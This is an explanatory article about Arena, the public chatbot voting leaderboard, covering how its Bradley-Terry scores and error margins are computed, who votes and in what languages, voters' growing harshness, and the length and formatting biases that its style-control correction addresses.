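# Public chatbot voting leaderboards and whose preferences they pass on to AI models

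## How blind votes became a ranking of chatbots (2023 to early 2024)

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a table of scores. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

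The chatbots on the site are large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer requests, commonly using records of which answers people prefer. A ranking by preference therefore gives developers a target, and the votes behind it can also serve as training material. Very few chatbot users ever vote on Arena. How much the voters' tastes shape the answers everyone else gets depends first on what a vote records and what a score means.

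When the site opened, developers tested chatbots mainly on fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' main account of their method, argued that a fixed test can end up in the text a model learns from. A high score may then show little more than memory. Test questions are also unlike requests for a poem or a travel plan, for which nobody can write an answer key.

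The founders had run into the problem with their own chatbot, Vicuna, which they had evaluated by having OpenAI's GPT-4 judge its answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, explained that this procedure gave them no practical way to keep adding models. They wanted a single ranking that could place a new model after relatively few trials, without comparing every pair of models many times, and chess already had a system for this.

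Their first ranking covered nine openly available models and used 4,700 votes collected over about a week. Vicuna came first with 1169 points, and LLaMA-13B, from the Meta model family that Vicuna was built on, came eighth with 932. A week later, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), from the founders' research group LMSYS, added the commercial models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude. By 22 May the total had reached 27,000 votes and GPT-4 led, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). In January 2024 Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

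### One battle

The site calls a single comparison a battle. The page suggests no subjects, so the visitor writes a prompt about anything, and two models answer side by side. If neither answer is clearly better, the visitor can keep talking to the same pair. The visitor then votes by clicking one of four buttons, which are one for each model, "tie" and "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

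The founders asked voters to compare answers instead of scoring them because they saw no way to get thousands of strangers to score by the same standard. A person who never gives more than seven out of ten and a person who often gives tens can still agree on which of two answers is better. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and the founders discarded conversations in which a model's or company's name came up. Arena still excludes votes from the modes in which visitors choose the models themselves, according to its *FAQ*. The voting procedure has hardly changed. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the same steps, with a new pair after every vote.

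Visitors vote without giving a reason, so a vote from someone who checked every fact affects the score as much as one from someone who skimmed for tone.

### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

Counting wins would make a poor ranking, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Elo, the chess rating system that the site first used, corrects for the opponent. Every player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected result:

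P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and K controls how much each game moves the rating. If K is 32 and two players start at 1000, the winner of the first game rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. If the loser wins the return game, their ratings become roughly 998.5 and 1001.5, so the more recent winner is about three points ahead even though each player has won once.

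Giving recent games extra weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, reported that the early ratings had varied considerably and that the group had struggled to find a K that kept them stable while letting new models climb quickly. The group had shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and recomputed the ratings for each, which steadied the scores but left the error margins too wide. Because it had the full history of battles, it could stop updating the ratings after each vote and instead fit all the votes at once.

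The method it adopted, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952 and uses the same win-probability formula. The difference lies in how one finds the ratings. The fit looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, whatever order they came in. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ [H log p + (1 − H) log(1 − p)]

over all battles, where p is the formula's chance that the first model wins, and H is 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add a theoretical reason for the change: a running Elo score never settles on a model's true strength, even with endless votes, while the all-at-once fit does, provided that a true strength exists.

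Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 battles. The best-fitting gap between their ratings is 100 points. If B also beats model C in 64 of 100, C is rated 200 points below A, and the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even without any battles between them. The site can therefore rank dozens of models without running many battles between every pair.

The Arena score is this fitted strength on the chess scale. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 1,500 has meaning only relative to the others. Adding 500 points to every score would change no prediction, so the overall level has to be set by convention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the site starts from 1,000 and then shifts all the scores so that one reference model, Mixtral-8x7B, has a score of 1,114.

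### Error margins and the choice of pairs

Each score has a margin of error, which LMArena's published ranking code can compute as a 95% confidence interval. Collecting the same number of votes again, from similar visitors with similar prompts, would give slightly different scores. Across many such repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the score that endless voting would produce. Chiang and colleagues calculated the margins with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people vote.

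The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample of votes. If the visitors differ from other chatbot users, more votes only make the estimate of the visitors' preferences more precise.

Votes were scarce in the first year, and the founders wanted to spend them where they would help most. At launch they favoured pairings that they expected to be strong ones, then switched to uniform random pairing. Their 2024 paper proposed a more deliberate rule, under which the chance of showing a given pair is proportional to

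√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of times the pair has met and V is the estimated variance of its results, so the expression is how much one more battle would shrink the error margin. For equal V, a pair with 100 battles is selected about thirty times as often as a pair with 1,000. The fit then weights each battle by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so the final score reflects an even mix of pairings.

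The founders tested the pairing rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. The rule needed 4,400 battles to estimate pairwise win rates to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The reduction was slight for the models' scores, from 17,200 battles to 16,400. People later disputed whether the site had followed the rule.

### What the scores take for granted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, sets out the conditions that make such scores trustworthy. One is that the battles used to calculate the scores must be a representative sample of how each model performs. Random assignment helps a lot because visitors cannot direct hard prompts to the models of a company they dislike, but it does not control who visits.

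Conditions also have to stay the same. In an example from Singh and colleagues, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. One can guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess but not at tennis. Arena faced a version of this problem in its first year. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 in late 2023, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, giving the older one a 57% chance of winning between them. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the site had retired it in the summer, so its votes came from an earlier period, with different opponents and possibly different visitors. LMSYS put it back online, and after 1,000 new votes its win rates were holding up.

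The fit also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that human choices can instead form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose three models form a cycle in which each beats the next in 64 of 100 battles. Every model then has 100 wins from 200 battles, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pairing, although the actual split is 64 to 36.

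Finally, a chain of opponents has to connect every model to every other. If two groups of models never meet, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. It is also a problem if one group wins every battle against the other, because the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

### Reading the top of the table

The formula turns any lead into a win chance, leaving ties aside.

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Win chance |
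|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text table in the week to 6 September 2026 with a score of 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Claude Opus 4.6, in its high-effort setting, followed with 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes. A two-point lead means that the leader would win about 503 of 1,000 decisive battles, but the votes don't establish even that small a lead. If the two errors are independent, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from four points in favour of the second model to eight in favour of the first. The tenth model scored 1492, so the first would beat it about 52% of the time.

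Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number whose upper end exceeds its own lower end. By this rule, six of the ten leading models in that September week could have ranked first. First place was also fragile in older Arena data, where Huang and colleagues found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model held it. The leading models also change quickly. By 22 November, two Google models led, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to the later edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

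All these numbers describe the preferences of the people who voted, whom the founders expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Preference overlaps with quality but is not the same thing. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge a sample of 160 battles, blind, using a search engine to check facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The founders attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The agreement is decent for votes by unpaid strangers, but the sample was small and had GPT-4 Turbo on one side of every battle, so it provides little evidence about near-equal models at the top of the table.

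### How preferences train a chatbot

Developers use the same kind of record to train chatbots. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a model that can already produce passable answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer stores each prompt with the preferred and rejected answers as preference data. The developer uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, to give a numerical score to any answer to any prompt. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

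The reward model usually rests on Bradley-Terry as well. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives, the strength r belongs to a single answer instead of a whole chatbot:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

For each stored pair, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scored the preferred answer one unit higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the preferred answer one unit lower, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. By reducing the total penalty, the reward model learns what the people in the data tend to pick, and it applies the same pattern to prompts that none of them wrote.

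The formula has no term for who made each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how preferences differ between groups of judges. Suppose six in ten voters always want a direct opinion and four in ten always want a neutral survey of views. The stored pairs would look the same if every voter chose the opinion 60% of the time. The reward model scores the opinion higher for all users, and a chatbot trained hard enough against it will give opinions to the other four in ten as well. If seven in ten voters had preferred the survey, the same procedure would have pushed the chatbot toward surveys.

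## Who votes and what they ask (2023 to 2026)

The voters who could push a chatbot toward giving opinions or toward surveying views neutrally are mostly anonymous. Public data include how often they vote, which languages they write in and roughly what they ask about, but very little about who they are. The founders at LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that such a crowd could bias the results.

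### From 90,000 users to 82 million votes

By January 2024, LMSYS had collected votes from some 90,000 users, a large number for the field, with an average of 2.7 votes each. The founders compared their data with an earlier preference dataset from Anthropic, which had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in one language. Those 143 people were probably not a better sample of chatbot users than Arena's voters, who may also be unrepresentative.

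Most visitors to Arena don't vote. The founders estimated from web analytics that more than a million people had visited by March 2024, so perhaps one visitor in ten had voted. Some of the others came for the site's direct chat, which doesn't involve battles. Many people also leave battles unfinished. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the site had served tens of millions of pairings and collected a little over three million votes. People who read both answers and leave without voting may have different tastes from those who vote, but the scores include only the voters' preferences.

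A small minority of voters casts a large share of the votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted 491,867 voter codes in the public log of 1.8 million battles up to August 2024. The most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes they analysed, and the roughly 6% of codes that voted over a period of at least a month cast 29%. Because Arena derives the code from the network address, someone who votes from home and from a phone can appear as two voters, and people in an office with a shared connection can appear as one.

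The May 2025 redesign of the site made it easier for one person to cast many votes in a sitting. After each vote, the visitor can ask a follow-up question and get answers from a new pair of models, which both see the previous winning answer as part of the conversation. Every vote in a session counts toward the scores. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that in the data released that July, about 30% of votes came after the first vote in a session, and one session reached 118 votes.

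The totals Arena advertises have since become much larger and harder to interpret. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Yet the text ranking, which compares chatbots on written answers, had only 5,781,909 votes on 11 April, according to messengerbot.app's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Two months of growth can't explain the difference, because Arena (2026) reported only 6,820,793 text votes on 10 June.

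The two totals cover different things. As of 22 May, Arena had counted 26,760,111 votes on image editing, roughly four times as many as on text. Together, these make up about 34 million of the 82 million votes. Arena gave no breakdown of the 82 million, so the remaining 48 million could include votes on image generation, video and web design, and perhaps votes that it leaves out of its rankings. The larger total is about twelve times the number of votes behind the chatbot ranking.

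Arena's image-editing and text vote counts have both kept growing. Arena listed 32,025,912 image-editing votes on 16 November 2026. On 22 November, the text ranking had 9,241,799 votes from Arena's visitors, and it had grown by about 14,700 votes a day since June. In early 2024, the site collected one or two thousand a day.

### Hobbyists, developers and missing demographics

None of these counts shows who the voters are. Each record in the 2024 log contains a voter code, a time, the language of the prompt and other details of the prompt and answers, but not the voter's age, sex, education, occupation or country. The main fields of the 140,000 conversations released in July 2025 don't include these either, so nobody can work out from these datasets what share of voters are women or graduates, or live in India. Arena has claimed users in 150 countries, as messengerbot.app reported, but that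 doesn't show how many voters are in each.

Some of the voters' behaviour fits the founders' expectation. LMSYS saw votes spike when it added new models or updated the ranking. In 2025 LMArena said that its community consistently asked for frequent access to the best models and early access to the newest, so the site showed both more often. People who want help with everyday tasks don't usually time their visits to a model launch. This evidence is circumstantial, because a launch can draw extra hobbyist voters (people who come mainly to try out and compare models) without changing what everyone else comes for.

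Singh and colleagues describe users as leaning toward developers and suggest that this leads to too many puzzles, mathematics problems and questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". The large share of coding prompts makes the lean plausible but doesn't prove it, because a hobbyist who never writes software at work may also ask two chatbots to code a small game to see which one can.

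A few users vote without judging the answers. The founders found some who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and tried to detect such users from their votes alone. Their method compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and flags users whose votes, taken together, would be very unlikely from an ordinary voter. They tested it on 25 users they had picked out as abnormal and 25 normal ones. The stricter of two settings caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. The test was small, but it suggests that a filter that rarely flags normal users would miss about half of the abnormal ones. Users who behaved oddly only some of the time were the hardest to catch.

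### Languages

In the founders' data up to January 2024, 77% of Arena conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) reports a similar split in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023, with over 70% in English and about 6% in Simplified Chinese, the second most common language. That collection is weak evidence about the general public because it contains only conversations that users chose to share. Arena users and the ChatGPT users who shared their conversations could both differ from ordinary users in the same direction.

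Arena's language mix then changed quickly. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The starting figure is uncertain because the site opened only in the last week of that April, and elsewhere in the paper they put the initial English share at over 80%, which would leave less than 20% for other languages. The increase is clear with either starting figure.

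Russian accounted for much of it, growing from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a separate Chinese ranking, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The timing suggests that the new ranking drew those voters in. If it did, the site's choices about what to publish can change whose votes it collects.

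Chen and colleagues report votes by language for the 1.26 million battles they analysed, most of them from the first eight months of 2024.

| Prompt language | Votes | Share of all votes analysed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 716,620 | 56.8% |
| Chinese | 132,682 | 10.5% |
| Russian | 113,583 | 9.0% |
| German | 35,544 | 2.8% |
| Korean | 31,229 | 2.5% |
| Japanese | 25,218 | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 21,987 | 1.7% |

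These shares don't follow the number of speakers. Spanish has several times as many speakers as Korean but received fewer votes. They also don't reliably indicate voters' nationality, because many people whose first language isn't English write to chatbots in English.

By mid-2025 the site was receiving prompts in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. The overall ranking pools them all, so it mostly reflects judgments of English answers. Speakers of other languages can consult separate rankings, but these are based on far fewer votes. On 21 December 2025 the French ranking had 52,096 votes for 178 models, according to LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). The top model had received only 179 votes. Its score was 1503, plus or minus 47 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

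### Topics and difficulty

To find out what people asked, LMSYS used a program to convert each early prompt into 1,536 numbers, giving similar numbers to prompts with similar meanings. It then compressed these to five numbers per prompt and grouped prompts whose numbers were close, with at least 32 prompts in each group. GPT-4 Turbo read ten examples from each group and named it. This produced 600 topics, the largest with only about 1% of prompts. Poetry writing accounted for 1.1%, wordplay and linguistic analysis for 0.7%, and travel itineraries for 0.4%.

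The founders took this as a sign of diversity, which seems fair, but almost any collection would look diverse when sorted into such narrow topics. Python basics, Python games, database queries and multi-threaded C++ programs were each a separate topic, with 0.2% or 0.3% of prompts. The largest topic could therefore be small even if the prompts were heavily concentrated on programming.

The mix of topics matters because the gap between two models depends on the task. The founders took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an openly available model from Meta. GPT-4 had a win rate of 96.7% on Python games and 53.3% on film recommendations, equivalent to leads of nearly 590 points and about 23 points on the Arena scale. With only 30 prompts per topic, these values are rough, but voters who asked mainly about films would have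 found the two models nearly equal, while voters who asked mainly about programming would have found GPT-4 far better.

LMArena sorted later prompts into much broader categories. The figures below cover prompts entered on the redesigned site from late May to 25 July 2025, and count each session once. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of prompts |
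|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 37.33% |
| Coding | 25.78% |
| Instruction following | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn | 17.76% |
| Long query | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | 11.65% |
| Mathematics | 6.94% |

Compared with earlier data, hard prompts and coding had increased substantially, while instruction following, mathematics and creative writing had declined. Some of this change came from the labelling, which is done by an AI model that the site had since replaced. LMArena tested the old and new models on a small set of prompts with reference labels from four other models. When the old model labelled a prompt as instruction following, it was right only 57% of the time, though it found 89% of the true cases. The new model was right 89% of the time and found 70% of the true cases.

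Given these rates, the switch would change some of the reported shares even if visitors kept asking the same things. The reported share equals the true share multiplied by the proportion of true cases the labeller finds and divided by the proportion of its labels that are correct. For instruction following, the reported share is 1.57 times the true share with the old labeller and 0.79 times with the new one, so the switch alone would cut it in half. For hard prompts, the switch would raise the reported share by about 20%, so part of the reported rise in difficulty may come from the new labeller. The switch can't explain the decline in creative writing, because the two labellers would report almost the same share. Visitors seem to have asked for less of it, at least relative to everything else.

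Singh and colleagues note that the site capped prompts at 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words of English, which ruled out questions about a long contract or a large body of code. The average prompt in the founders' data was about 95 tokens (word pieces), so the cap probably affected few of the people who used the site, though it may have kept others away. The founders cautioned that prompts typed into a public chat page could differ from those in specialised professional work or in companies' own products.

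The topics people ask about are uneven too. Singh and colleagues cite a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Dozens in 33,000 is a fraction of a percent, though, and without the same count for ordinary chatbot users, we can't tell whether Arena is unusual. The skew toward coding matters more, because coding makes up a quarter of all prompts.

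### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The voters' standards have changed along with their languages and topics. Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes its developer has changed it. Chen and colleagues asked whether the voters had changed too. Arena suits this question because it kept showing voters some models that stayed the same, with the models' names hidden.

They took the public log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only battles between models that shouldn't have changed. These were 33 dated versions that developers offer as fixed and 73 models with published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They excluded 23 names behind which the model could change, such as "claude-1". This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They then fitted

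chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline for the pair + b × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own baseline, so b depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. A weak pair that drew many rejections from the start can't produce a trend by itself.

In the regression, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. The rise was also visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for every one of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

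Voters' standards rose about as fast as the models on the site improved. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

Harder prompts seem to explain little of the monthly rise, even though the mix of queries changed. Controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points, and it was 1.30 points for easy English prompts with a single question and answer. The log contains no text, so verdicts on identical prompts can't be compared. Some unmeasured change in what people asked could therefore remain, but it would have to be large to account for the whole trend. The rise also appeared in every major language and during periods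 when the site's interface stayed the same.

The same pattern could have appeared if later arrivals were simply more critical people. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter codes that were active for at least a month. Within the same code, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller set of 11,642 votes, which compared the same code on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error. This suggests that individual voters were becoming harsher. Newcomers were harsher too, as their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived.

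The paper's explanation is that people judge a chatbot against what they have come to expect from chatbots. Seeing one strong model didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, which fits a slow change in expectations better than a reaction to the previous model. But the log doesn't record which other AI systems people had used, and the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the same months. The data therefore can't show whether the cause was better models or something else that grew steadily in that period. They also can't show whether voters came to demand more or learned to spot mistakes.

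Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. When they picked a winner, they picked the stronger model 66.7% of the time, and that share showed no trend in 2024. In the first months, when there were few votes and most models were weak, the share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level before settling at 4 to 6 points below it. The evidence that these choices were stable therefore comes mainly from after November 2023.

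This kind of drift should not change the ranking, which depends on which model wins, but it can shrink the gaps between scores. In a hypothetical matchup, voters choose a winner in 64% of battles, and the stronger model wins two-thirds of those. If every other vote counts as half a win for each side, which is how Chen and colleagues treated "both are bad" in their own ratings, the stronger model leads by about 75 points. If rejections grow until voters choose a winner in only 50% of battles, and the stronger model still wins two-thirds of those, its lead falls to 58 points. The study found about as large a change in how often voters chose a winner for the same pairs during 2024.

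## How length and formatting win votes, and the attempt to correct for it (2024 to 2026)

Voters may pick the worse answer. The Berkeley students who re-judged 160 early battles sometimes disagreed with each other, mostly because some prompts had no single right answer. They generally disagreed with the voters more often than with each other, and the founders attributed most of the extra disagreement to voters' mistakes. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle, and few visitors to a free website are likely to spend that long.

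### What careless votes do to the scores

The voters' mistakes favored the weaker model. LMSYS reported how often the voters and the two students preferred GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model in all of these battles. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the time according to the voters, but 89.4% and 86.9% according to the students. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 76.3% of the time according to the voters, but 82.5% and 89.4% according to the students. On the Arena scale, the voters' verdicts put GPT-4 Turbo about 254 points ahead of Llama-2-13B, roughly a quarter to a third less than the 329 to 370 points from the students' verdicts.

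Mistakes like these bring the models' scores closer together but don't necessarily change their order. If every voter tossed a coin in one battle out of ten, all the win rates would move toward 50%, but the better model would still come out ahead. Mistakes distort the ranking more when they follow a visible feature of the answers. If hurried voters default to the longer answer, a long-winded model gains on a terse one, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this.

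Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, argues in an undated post that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emoji. Its staff went through 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. According to the winning answer in one case, a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the losing answer was right.

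Surge AI has a commercial interest, because it sells the kind of judgment that Arena collects for free. In the main text of its post, it doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or whether its judges knew which answer had won, and it gives no measurement to support its figure of two seconds. The 52% isn't comparable with the 17% to 27% disagreement in the founders' check, because GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead of its opponents there, and even careful judges disagree more when two answers are close.

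Surge AI also overstates its case when it claims that the site has no quality control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its removal of repeated prompts in July 2025, which discards about 10% of votes, and in September it added a filter for users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. But neither filter checks whether the winning answer was true, so the complaint is still partly right.

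There is better evidence that people forgive factual errors. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, assembled machine-written answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and AI judges compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Because the flaws were deliberate, this result doesn't depend on guessing which of two ordinary answers was better.

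### The correction of August 2024

By the summer of 2024, some of Arena's ranks looked odd to people who used the models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's much-admired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. LMSYS suspected that the cause was response length and Markdown, the plain-text marks that a chat page turns into headings, bold type and lists.

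The correction, called style control, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each β is a model's strength, and multiplying it by about 174 gives Arena points. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, headers, bold passages or lists. Each γ is that feature's weight in the votes. The fit estimates strengths and weights together, so a corrected score estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

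LMSYS calculated z for each feature by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. On this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2% and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 points and would win about 56% of decisive battles between two equally strong models. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019, or about 5, 4 and 3 points. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the weight of lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore hard to distinguish from a preference for long answers, which tend to contain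 more lists.

The effect on individual models depended on their habits. These are places in the overall ranking, where models can tie:

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
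| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the correction for length and formatting, four models that had shared sixth place ranked anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though formatting has the smaller weights. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall table lists the model sixth both before and after the correction. On hard prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

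Style control began as an optional view and later became the default. The exact date is unclear, but the change must have come by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its ranking of search-equipped chatbots would return to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because style had different effects there. In October 2026 the tracking site llmreference.com still described style control as the default view of the text ranking, so the scores readers see there by default are already partly adjusted for presentation.

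Arena has since used the same method on biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes.

### Tone and emoji

Meanwhile, answers on the site were getting longer and more heavily formatted. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study from the University of Toronto, compared released Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 with others from April to July 2025. The average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. The share of answers with emoji rose from 2% to 15%. The two periods had different models, so the averages don't show why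 answers changed.

In April 2025 the site's researchers extended style control to tone and the number of emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots for insults and enjoy them.

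Those win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. In the full fit, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emoji had a weight slightly below zero. Emoji seem to have helped a model little beyond the effect of the cheerful prose around them, which doesn't fit Surge AI's account very well. Adding the new terms moved Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up.

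Tone is also harder to separate from substance than the number of headers. Among the sample answers that LMArena published, the very positive one praises a "delightful question" about James Dean's dog. The very negative one bluntly but correctly says that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. If bluntness and correctness often go together on trick questions, a correction for tone will raise blunt models' scores by more than voters had lowered them for tone.

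### What won votes in French

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government, where Zilinskas works. They left out ties and reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

They measured word variety by moving a 50-word window through each answer, dividing the number of different words in the window by 50, and averaging the results. Dividing the number of different words in the whole answer by its total word count would give longer answers lower scores, because common words recur. The moving window largely avoids this problem.

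For each feature, the table shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer is one standard deviation higher on that feature, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
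| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

None of these effects is large for a single battle. Between equally strong models, an 11% gain in odds means winning 52.6% of the time, and a 16.8% gain means 53.9%. The estimates also shrink as more features are added to the fit, because the same answers tend to be long, bold and full of lists. In the last column, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The results for bold text and varied vocabulary were the most robust when the researchers changed the specification. The vocabulary effect remained, though it fell to 13.3%, when they removed capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names. It may partly reflect the use of precise, topic-specific terms, which many readers would consider a merit.

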